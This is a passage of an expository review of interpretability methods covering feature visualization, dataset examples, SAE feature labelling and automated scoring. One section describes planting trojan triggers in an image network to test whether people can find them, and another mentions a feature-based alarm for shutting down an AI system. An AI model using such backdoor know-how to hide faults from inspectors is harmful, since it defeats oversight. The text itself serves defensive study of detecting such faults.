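Some of these assumptions help a little even where the table has "No". A convex function cannot rise above a straight line between two of its points, so the error that no rule can avoid falls from half the range to a quarter. A limit on steepness rules out functions like g. If a function of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, that value could be anything from 0 to 1.

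The result for affine functions with several inputs is the most surprising, since these are about the simplest units a network could have. Consider a unit with two pixels as its input:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − c)x₁ − cx₂ + c

For any c between 0 and 1, the lowest activation is 0, at (0, 1), and the highest is 1, at (1, 0). The optimized images therefore show that the unit activates most strongly when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, but not how much each pixel affects the activation. When both are bright, the activation is 1 − c, which is 0.99 if c is 0.01 and 0.01 if c is 0.99.

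A penalty can restore this information. In the stitching example, the penalty on s² + r² gave an image whose two properties were in the same proportion as their weights. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally that a penalty could let a researcher recover an affine function from its optimized images. So a penalty does not always distort the evidence, but reading the weights from the image requires knowing that the unit is affine.

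If the theory describes real networks, units that behave more like affine functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human prediction scores. They started an optimization from each of a unit's top photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and how far the image strayed from a straight path had no relationship to the scores. They regard the result as preliminary.

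### How much the worst case matters

One objection is that the theorems concern worst cases. They prove that a misleading function exists, but not that training a network on photographs would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that whether training would do so is an open question, but argue that their counterexamples are simple functions a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones.

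The reply is reasonable, but the table's row on trained networks supports it less than one might expect. For their proof, Geirhos and colleagues construct training data for which the misleading function is the best possible answer. This shows that training does not by itself rule out misleading units. It does not show how common they are in networks trained on ImageNet, which a researcher looking at a real unit needs to know.

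The theorems only require a large error on a single image, so a rule could fail that test and still be accurate nearly everywhere. For a black box, however, no rule can guarantee a small average error. The function g is close to 0 for almost every input. Its mirror image, which climbs to 0.99 by x = 0.02 and then rises slowly to 1, is close to 1 for almost every input. The two functions have the same extremes and differ by 0.97 on average, so any rule has an average error of at least 0.485 on one of them.

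Geirhos and colleagues explain that Theorem 2 is compatible with the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, in which participants did much better than chance with optimized images. A person's way of reading optimized images can work for a particular unit. For each unit it works for, there is another possible unit that has the same optimized images but for which it does not work, and the person cannot know in advance which one is in the network. The participants' task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because the photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activations.

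This explanation resolves the contradiction, but it also limits what we can conclude from the theorems about practice. If people usually beat chance, the units that training produces must be easier to predict from optimized images than the worst case, at least near their extreme activations. But accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance for slightly less extreme photographs, as it would if many units resembled g more than f. The drop could also have other explanations, including the difference Geirhos and colleagues found in how InceptionV1 processes the two kinds of image.

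### The top photographs are extremes too

The theorems give no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even quite close to those points. Their method of altering a network would also work on natural examples. If the extra term switched on for the top 5% of photographs, it could change which ones ranked highest without changing the unit's usual behaviour.

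The top of a ranking can reveal little about a unit. If a dataset has 50,000 photographs with amounts of fur spread evenly from 0 to 1, f and g rank them in the same order, so their top nine photographs are identical. Those nine make up 0.018% of the dataset. Their activations all exceed 0.9998 for f and 0.99 for g, so printing the activation beside each photograph would hardly help to tell the two units apart.

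But a dataset also contains the rest of the ranking. A researcher can divide the range of activations into ten equal intervals, as Gorton did for curve detectors. About 5,000 photographs then fall into each interval for f, while more than 49,000 fall into the lowest interval for g. The difference is obvious, and researchers can find it with existing methods by looking at photographs they don't usually examine.

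Random photographs also allow a statistical guarantee that extremes do not. Suppose a researcher uses a label to predict whether each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs will activate a unit above some level. The share of correct predictions will usually be within about three percentage points of the label's accuracy on the whole collection, whatever function the unit computes. The guarantee covers only photographs from that collection, and a rare feature may activate on too few of them for the test to be informative. Still, the impossibility results depend on the researcher seeing only the extremes, and researchers can examine other photographs too.

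### From a single maximum to a distribution

Zhou and colleagues propose to stop looking for a single maximum altogether. In their account, a feature's explanation is a probability distribution over images, and a researcher looks at samples from it. Let p be the distribution of natural images and q the distribution that explains the feature. They want q to activate the feature and also to stay close to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

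KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and becomes large when q often produces images that are rare under p.

Showing only photographs above a threshold m amounts to requiring that every image in q exceed m. The closest distribution to p that does this is p itself with everything below the threshold removed. Zhou and colleagues require only that the average activation reach m. The closest distribution is then

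q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every natural image stays in the distribution, but its probability grows with its activation. The number β sets how strongly, and a researcher raises it until the average activation reaches m.

The proof is short. For any distribution q, the definitions give

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[a] − log Z(β)

If the average activation E_q[a] is at least m, the right-hand side is at least βm − log Z(β), because a KL divergence is never negative. It equals this lower bound only when q is q_β.

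Zhou and colleagues prove that the reweighted distribution is never further from p, the distribution of natural images, than the thresholded one with the same average activation. For example, suppose a feature's activations on photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Photographs above a threshold of 3 have an average activation of 3.28, and 28% of them are within 0.1 of the threshold. The reweighted distribution with the same average is a normal curve centred on 3.28, so it also includes images with activations of 2 or 5. Its KL divergence from natural images is about 5.4, compared with 6.6 for the photographs above the threshold.

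Their account also puts natural examples and optimized images on one scale. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of q_β(x) is log p(x) + βa(x). The single most probable image is therefore

argmax over x of [a(x) + (1/β) log p(x)]

This has the same form as the formula for an optimized image, with −(1/β) log p(x) in place of the penalty λR(x), so a penalty is a rough guess about which images are natural. If p instead assigns equal probability to each photograph in a dataset and zero to everything else, increasing β concentrates q_β on the photographs with the highest activation. The methods differ in what they use for p, how large β is, and whether the researcher sees samples or only the most probable image.

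| Evidence | What stands in for p | Strength β | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | The dataset | 0 | Samples |
| Top natural examples | The dataset | Very large | The few most probable images |
| Optimized image with a penalty | exp(−λR(x)) | 1 | The most probable image |
| Optimized image without a penalty | All images equally likely | Any above 0 | The most probable image |
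| Zhou and colleagues' proposal | A model of natural images | Set by the target activation | Samples |

Looking at only the most probable image can mislead even when p is exactly right. For example, suppose each pixel in an image varies independently around grey according to a bell curve. The most probable image is plain grey, but almost every sample looks like noise. With 1,000 pixels, the chance that a sample lies within half the typical distance from plain grey is below 10⁻⁶⁰. An optimized image can likewise be the most probable member of a distribution whose other members look quite different.

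In the stitching example, an accurate p would give the checkerboard a probability of zero, so it would never appear, however large β was. In practice, p is a model that may give such a pattern a tiny probability. Suppose baseballs have a probability of 1 in 100 and an activation of 2.5, and checkerboards have a probability of 1 in a trillion and an activation of 15. Checkerboards overtake baseballs once β exceeds about 1.84. A moderate β gives images like the top photographs, and a large one gives images like those from optimization without a penalty.

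Zhou and colleagues measured this movement away from natural images with EnergyDPS, a diffusion-based method for drawing approximate samples from q_β. For one feature, they generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths and compared them with unguided images from the same diffusion model. On a standard measure of the difference between sets of images, two unguided sets differed by 0.32. The guided sets differed from the unguided images by 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 as the feature's average activation rose from 6.2 to 10.3 and then 16.2.

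The proposal deals with three of the four sources of disagreement. It searches beyond the dataset, replaces an arbitrary penalty with a model of natural images, and lets the researcher choose how extreme the activation should be. But the results still depend on that model, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may hide unnatural patterns that affect the network.

It does not separate properties that occur together. If two images x and y activate the feature equally, then

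q_β(x)/q_β(y) = p(x)/p(y)

so their relative frequency is the same as in natural images, whatever the value of β. Suppose 90% of baseball photographs show grass and the grass has no effect on the unit. Then 90% of the baseballs in the samples will also be on grass. To find out that the grass is irrelevant, a researcher still has to remove it from an image and measure the activation again.

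## Where dataset examples mislead or fall short

The top examples for a unit depend on the dataset as well as on the unit. Most studies of image networks search ImageNet or a similar dataset, so they reveal little about how much the choice of dataset matters. Language model researchers can choose between very different collections of text, and the same neuron can appear to represent something completely different when they search a second collection.

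### One neuron, several meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of numbers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) searched four datasets separately for the sentences that most activate individual neurons in this vector. The datasets were Quora questions, questions paired with possible answers, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Annotators then read the top sentences and looked for a pattern.

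The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron often shared a clear pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset tended to share a different pattern that was just as clear. Someone who had searched only Wikipedia would have had a plausible label for the neuron and no sign that anything was wrong with it. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, so the problem is not limited to polysemantic neurons.

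Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron computes

a = 2p + 2q

where p measures how strongly a sentence refers to past events and q how strongly it asks for advice. In a collection of questions, p may be close to zero throughout, so the top sentences will all ask for advice. In a history book, q is close to zero and the top sentences will all describe past events. Each label works within its own dataset, and neither predicts what the neuron does in the other.

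The other cause is the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Suppose a dataset has 100 topics with 100 sentences each. Along a randomly chosen direction, the topics' average positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences within each topic vary by only 0.1. The furthest topic will typically be at about 2.5 and the next at about 2.15. The top ten sentences will then usually all come from one topic, and an annotator will see an obvious theme even though the direction is random.

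I find this the more worrying of the two causes because it makes a coherent set of top examples weak evidence that a unit represents anything in particular. Passi and colleagues' finding that people could match images for an untrained network supports this conclusion.

The paper recommends testing a hypothesis on several datasets. Each dataset has to be searched separately, because the top ten sentences from a merged collection could all come from the dataset with the highest activations. The illusion may be less common among SAE features, because SAE training selects directions that are rarely active, unlike random directions.

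A narrow dataset can also make a neuron look meaningless. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) used a dataset of simple shapes to examine neurons in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Some neurons were highly selective, and their top images mostly contained a single object with the preferred property. Others had no visible pattern in their top images. The paper suggests that these neurons probably prefer something rare or absent in the dataset. That is plausible, but it could also be true of the selective neurons. A neuron that picks out one colour among simple shapes might respond far more strongly to something that a dataset of shapes doesn't include.

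### From the strongest activations to the middle

Top examples can also mislead about the rest of the same dataset. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may show only one of several things it responds to, and they mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Lions could be missing from the top nine even if the unit's response to them were only modestly weaker. If a dataset has 1,000 photographs of each, with average activations of 10 for humans and 8 for lions and a standard deviation of 1 for both, the chance that even one lion reaches the top nine is below 1%.

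In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations. To avoid this problem in their evaluation, they divided the range between zero and each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE features without knowing which were which. The scores reflected how confident and specific the researcher's interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effect on the model's output.

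The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant the annotator found the feature quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than those with weaker activations. One annotator did all the scoring and scored only about 2.5 intervals per item, so the result describes features as a group but is weak evidence about how any one feature's meaning changes across intervals.

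Equal intervals also make features look easier to interpret than they are. Most features are weakly active far more often than they are strongly active, so an interval near the top may hold very few examples and still count as much as one near the bottom. As a result, the median interval can be easy to interpret even when the median activation is hard to interpret.

The researchers could measure this precisely for one feature, which responds to Arabic script, because a program can recognize Arabic characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Even the weakest activations are evidence of Arabic, which is about 190 times as common there as in the training text overall, but a person who took every weak activation as a sign of Arabic would be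 wrong three times out of four.

A neuron's top examples can also hide something that the model represents. The Arabic feature's direction includes 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. When the researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron in the layer for Arabic script, they found it in only one example, for one neuron. Anyone who relied on those lists would have concluded that the layer hardly represents Arabic.

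Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations may be inconsistent because the SAE has found a direction at a slight angle to the right one. A small error would be enough. If the learned direction is off by 10 degrees and leans towards an unrelated property, the activation is

a = cos(10°)u + sin(10°)v ≈ 0.98u + 0.17v

where u is the strength of the intended property and v that of the unrelated one. An input with u = 10 and v = 0 has an activation of 9.8, while one with u = 0 and v = 10 has an activation of 1.7. The unrelated inputs would then fill the bottom fifth of the range and never appear among the top examples.

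### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The same pattern appears in a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Nearly all the inputs that activate one feature most strongly refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, but those that activate it more weakly include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

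To measure the change, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. A rating of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the text, and 3 meant it fitted cleanly. The strongest activations fitted the descriptions very well, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers had chosen these four features for their straightforward interpretations, so they were easy cases.

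Weak activations have several possible explanations, with different implications for the label. The activation might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, in which case the label is right. The feature might represent a broader idea of which the bridge is the central example, in which case the label is too narrow. The SAE might also have separated the features imperfectly, or other features might interfere. One feature that responds to transport infrastructure also activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. This looks more like a broader idea, perhaps of passing through something, than like noise.

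*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that appeared soon after that paper, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature at its median level is irrelevant to the bridge. The critique estimates by eye that the description fits only very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the feature's activations.

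Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less because the largest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the critique suggests weighting activations by size, by dividing the feature's total activation on relevant text by its total activation on all text. For example, suppose 10% of a feature's activations concern the bridge and average 8, while the other 90% concern other things and average 0.5. The label is right for 10% of the activations, but those activations make up 0.8/(0.8 + 0.45), or 64%, of the total.

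Which of these figures matters depends on what the label is for. A researcher who wants to know what the feature mostly contributes to the model's output should care more about the 64%. The 10% is the relevant figure for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active, because nine out of ten alarms would be false. The critique gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature is active. Raising the threshold would prevent many false alarms, but the alarm would miss errors that activate the feature weakly.

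Another response is to label ranges of activation instead of whole units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for different concepts have roughly bell-shaped distributions with distinct averages. For each concept, its method, NeuronLens, assigns the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on examples of that concept, and τ sets the width. If a neuron has an average activation of 6 on sports news and 3 on science news, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, then τ = 1 gives ranges of 5 to 7 and 2 to 4. The top examples would nearly all be about sports, even though the neuron also distinguishes science news from other text.

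This method needs examples already labeled by concept, so it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. A range also shows which activations are typical of a concept, but most texts with those activations may be about something else. Suppose 1% of texts are about sports, and the sports range contains 68% of those texts and 2% of all others. Then only about a quarter of the texts in that range are about sports.

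The tennis feature that Zhou and colleagues describe suggests that images have the same problem, which may be one reason people did so much worse on less extreme photographs.

### Faults that the dataset does not contain

Looking at more of the ranking cannot help if the important input is missing from the dataset. This matters most to people looking for faults, because a network may fail on the kind of input that nobody thought to collect.

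In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthetic images can help people identify the causes of a network's faults. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, which are faults that make the network give a particular wrong output whenever a certain trigger is present, and asked people to identify each trigger. Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they knew whether each answer was correct, which is rarely possible when someone interprets an ordinary unit.

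They planted the faults by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a small number of altered or relabelled images. There were three kinds of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
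| An object that was already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The network tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Half of the pasted pictures and styles changed the network's label for any image, and the other half did so only for images of one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was not supposed to affect images of other classes.

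A dataset without the trigger cannot reveal such a fault. Let f be the network with the fault and g the same network without it. If f and g produce the same activations for every image in the dataset D, so that

f(x) = g(x) for all x in D

then any method that uses only those activations must give the same result for both networks. That includes the top nine images, random images and images from every part of the ranking. In practice, planting the faults lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points, so the networks were not identical on D. But a small loss of accuracy gives no hint that green stars are involved.

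The argument is weaker for objects such as forks, which appear in ordinary photographs. The researchers relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each of these triggers. At that rate, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would include about 33 with a fork, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through every photograph that the network labelled "cicada" would have a good chance of noticing the forks. The nine photographs that activate the cicada output most strongly might still include no forks, if real cicadas activate it more.

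The study did not test this, because no condition showed people the ordinary top photographs for the affected class. It therefore shows how well synthetic images work when the dataset lacks the trigger, but not whether they work better than natural examples when the dataset contains it.

Even an image that contains the trigger does not always reveal it. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues tried 16 methods for highlighting the important parts of an image on photographs with the trigger pasted in. Most methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

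### Which synthetic images helped people

The researchers tested seven existing methods of making synthetic images and two new ones. For each fault, they made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that did best on that method's objective. Participants saw these ten images and chose the trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

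| Method | How it produces images | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimizes a trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization of the output unit, Fourier version | Optimizes an image as a sum of waves | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization of internal neurons, Fourier version | Does the same for ten neurons that strongly affect the output | Among the worst |
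| Feature visualization of internal neurons, CPPN version | Optimizes a small network that draws the image | In between |
| Adversarial patch | Optimizes a patch to paste into other photographs | In between |
| Feature visualization of the output unit, CPPN version | Optimizes a small network that draws the image | Among the best |
| RFLA-Perturb | Makes a patch by adjusting an image generator's internal activity | Among the best |
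| RFLA-Gen (new) | Retrains the generator to produce many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Finds real image patches that resemble synthetic ones to the network | Among the best |

With the best single method, people identified the triggers 49% of the time (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Correcting for guesses, as for the matching task, gives (0.49 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or about 0.42. People who saw all nine kinds of image together did slightly better than those who saw any one kind, but the difference was not significant.

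The best synthetic images were fairly useful for identifying objects and pasted pictures, but no method helped people identify styles. If people merely guessed on the four styles, an overall score of 49% would mean they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight triggers.

The Fourier version of ordinary feature visualization, which is the closest to the 2017 method, did badly, while the CPPN version was among the best. Both visualized the same output unit and differed only in how they constructed the image, so this is another case in which the researcher's choice of constraints determines what the images show.

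A likely reason for the failures is that pictures of cicadas activate the "cicada" output more strongly than a fork does, so maximizing the output favors cicadas over the fork. Tagade and Rumbelow, who later entered the competition with a method based on feature visualization, reported that maximizing the output tended to hide planted triggers behind the stronger features of the class. The patch methods instead search for a patch that makes the network output "cicada" when added to a photograph of something else.

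SNAFUE combines synthetic and natural evidence. It starts with ten synthetic patches that make the network give the wrong answer. It then searches 265,457 real image patches for those that produce similar activity in the network, excluding any that the network already associates with the target class. Finally, it pastes 300 candidates into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that change the network's answer most. People see real images, but the synthetic patches determine which ones, and the last step directly tests how the real patches affect the network's answer.

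SNAFUE has also found faults that nobody planted. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network label the envelope as a carton. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine published attacks of this type on ImageNet networks, without human help. It was much less successful between unrelated classes. Only one of 1,000 real patches meant to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects worked on at least half of the photographs.

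These results support using synthetic images to look for faults, but a real inspector would face a harder task than the participants did. Each method started from the class that the fault produced. An inspector without that information would have to check all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images from a single method at ten images per class. The inspector would also have no list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a fault tends to create a very strong association between the trigger and the answer, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

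### The competition

The 2024 competition removed the list of options from part of the task. The network contained four more faults whose triggers the organizers had kept secret, and entrants could use any method to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked between 18% and 40% of the time.

Five teams submitted guesses, and 15 of the 20 were right. Every team found the spoon. Nicolson, using a method called TextCAVs, and Yun and colleagues, using an improved version of RFLA-Gen, found all four triggers. The team that used SNAFUE found only the spoon, and its other guesses were a barrel, a white dog and boxing gloves. The teams were experts and knew which classes to examine, but the results show that people can find this kind of trigger without seeing it on a list.

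Yun and colleagues also set a new record for helping members of the public identify the original 12 triggers. Their generator learns to produce patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling the target class, which addresses the problem of people seeing the target (cicadas) instead of the trigger (forks). People still could not identify the style triggers, and the organizers could not tell whether the methods failed to reproduce the styles or people failed to recognize them.

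TextCAVs succeeded without showing anyone an image. It uses CLIP's text vectors and a simple linear map to convert a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal activity, then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the output for a class. A language model supplies a long list of words to try. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the method's success with the secret faults as evidence that it could support interactive debugging, in which a person tests new words as they think of them.

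The automated version of TextCAVs looks for words that affect the faulty network much more than they affect an ordinary network trained on the same classes. Yun and colleagues also compared the faulty network with a clean one. This comparison is very helpful when someone has planted a fault in one copy of a network. It would help less with a fault that comes from ImageNet, because another network trained on ImageNet would probably have it too.

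### Synthetic images and living neurons

Neuroscientists also choose between natural and synthetic images, but they cannot calculate the gradient of a living cell. They can instead train an artificial network to predict the cell's activity and optimize images for the network. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* did this for neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. The researchers chose several firing rates and optimized images to make the network predict each one, instead of maximizing the predicted rate.

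An image made this way shows what excites the model of the neuron. To find out whether it excites the neuron itself, researchers have to show it to the animal. They call the full procedure an inception loop. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons, trained networks to predict the responses, used the networks to make new images, and then showed the mice those images while recording the same neurons.

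Three studies showed in 2019 that this kind of search can work. Walker and colleagues used inception loops to find highly exciting images for neurons in mice. Bashivan and colleagues used a network model to make images that could drive sites in a monkey's visual cortex to higher activity than natural images had produced. Ponce and colleagues showed a monkey images from a generator, kept those that excited a neuron most, and combined and altered them to produce the next set, all without a model of the cell.

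When a synthetic image excites a cell more than any photograph in the experiment did, the photographs did not include the cell's strongest stimulus. This is direct evidence that a collection of natural images can be incomplete, and no one has to interpret the synthetic image to reach that conclusion. But it does not show what the cell contributes to ordinary vision, where that stimulus may never occur.

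Neuroscientists argued about this long before they had such methods. In 2005, Rust and Movshon defended artificial stimuli. They argued that natural images contain so many related properties that it is hard to tell which one a cell responds to, while a researcher can design a simple stimulus to test one hypothesis at a time. Felsen and Dan argued for natural stimuli the same year, because cells in the visual system can respond to natural scenes in ways that experiments with simple patterns would not predict. Supporters of optimized images and supporters of natural examples disagree in a similar way.

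Inception loops use natural images as training data and synthetic images to test a specific prediction, and the recording shows whether the prediction was right. The mouse study used this method to investigate invariance, meaning how much an image can change while still exciting the same cell. A single best image cannot show this, and a small set of photographs may not contain the right variations. The researchers also applied the method to a map of connections between neurons and found that cells that receive signals tend to be more invariant than the cells that send them.

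Natural images remain useful for forming hypotheses about living neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) takes the 15 images that most activate a monkey's neuron and the 15 that least activate it, and gives detailed captions of them to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model must describe what distinguishes the two sets and what can vary without much effect on the response. It is told to use concrete visual terms, so that it describes a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of "an eye". This makes a hypothesis easier to test, because a researcher can make an image of a glossy sphere that is not an eye. But because the model works from captions, it will probably miss any property they leave out, even one shared by all 15 of the most activating images.

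## Labelling language-model features from their top examples

An SAE trained on a large language model can have millions of features, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers have another language model write the labels. They collect passages that activate a feature, ask the model for a label that fits them, and then ask a language model to use the label to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

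*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 to write and score a label for each one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to SAE features and introduced scoring methods that take less compute.

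### From passages to a label

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates most strongly in passages about buffers. It is one of about 131,000 features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers searched 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text for passages that activated each feature. About 15% of the features never activated on this text, so nobody could have labelled them from it. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

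Llama 3.1 70B wrote each feature's label from 40 passages. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Llama's label for the buffer feature, based on the passages that activated it most strongly, described things that separate, shield or protect, and gave physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as examples.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

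Bills and colleagues score a label by simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions pₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are averages over all the tokens. Suppose the passage is "a buffer zone between them" and the buffer feature's activations on the five words are 0, 8, 4, 0 and 0. The model predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The numerator is then 56 and the denominator is √(51.2 × 80) = 64, so the score is 0.875. The prediction loses some credit for missing the activation on "zone", but none for predicting 10 instead of 8, because correlation ignores scale.

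OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly.

Paulo and colleagues replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides whether each passage activates the feature. They used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activations, and 100 passages that did not activate it. The buffer label scored 0.74, which means the model judged 148 of the 200 passages correctly. It could have done so by accepting 50 of the activating passages and rejecting 98 of the others, or by accepting 98 and rejecting 50, so the score alone does not show whether a label is too narrow or too broad.

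In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the label fits them. The buffer label scored 0.80. A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The model could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb, but these verbs are so common that the label did not help it pick out the right passages.

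Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

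### Strong examples or the whole range

Llama wrote a different label when given passages from the buffer feature's whole range of activations. This label covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*. Several of these words are closer in spelling than in meaning, so the feature may respond partly to the letters "buff". This was not apparent from the passages that activated the feature most strongly, because the idea of protection fitted them just as well.

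The wider label scored much better, but the result was the opposite for a feature that responds to descriptions of food. Its strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers, while random activating passages led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. The last row of the table gives median scores from a test on more than 500 features.

| Feature | Top examples: fuzzing | Top examples: detection | Whole range: fuzzing | Whole range: detection |
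|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The choice of examples can determine whether an individual label is good, but it makes only a small difference on average. On a third score, which measures how similar the label and the passages are in meaning, labels from the top examples even did better (0.70 against 0.66).

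Labels from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but worse at recognizing passages that activated it weakly. A test that uses only strong activations does not detect this weakness. For example, suppose a scorer using a narrow label accepts every passage in the top tenth of activations, 90% in the next tenth, and so on down to 10% in the bottom tenth. It also rejects 98% of non-activating passages. The label then scores (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99 on the top tenth alone, but (0.55 + 0.98)/2, or about 0.77, on the whole range.

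Neither way of choosing examples works well if one short label has to cover several meanings. *FADE* (2025) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to certain names, to the word "is" in some contexts and to some patterns in computer code. One labelling method described the names and another included "is". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tries to avoid such partial labels by taking 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, sorting them into clusters and labelling each cluster separately. This could help with the unit in *FADE*, but it would miss any meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

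### Random passages make the test easy

A good label should also exclude passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but testing it on random non-activating passages will rarely reveal the mistake. If one in 500 of those passages contains "stop", a test with 100 of them has an 82% chance of including no passage with the word, in which case the broad label could get a perfect score.

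The buffer feature has the same problem. The label from its top examples seems to cover a garden wall, since a wall separates one thing from another, but a passage about a wall may not activate the feature. Testing the label on random passages provides little evidence about whether it is too broad, because few of them will mention walls, fences or shields.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking harder passages from features with similar directions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave people a label and two passages similar in meaning, only one of which activated the feature, and asked them to choose the one that did. This is a much better test of the boundary between a feature and its neighbours, but the activating passages were all strong examples, so it would still miss failures on weak ones.

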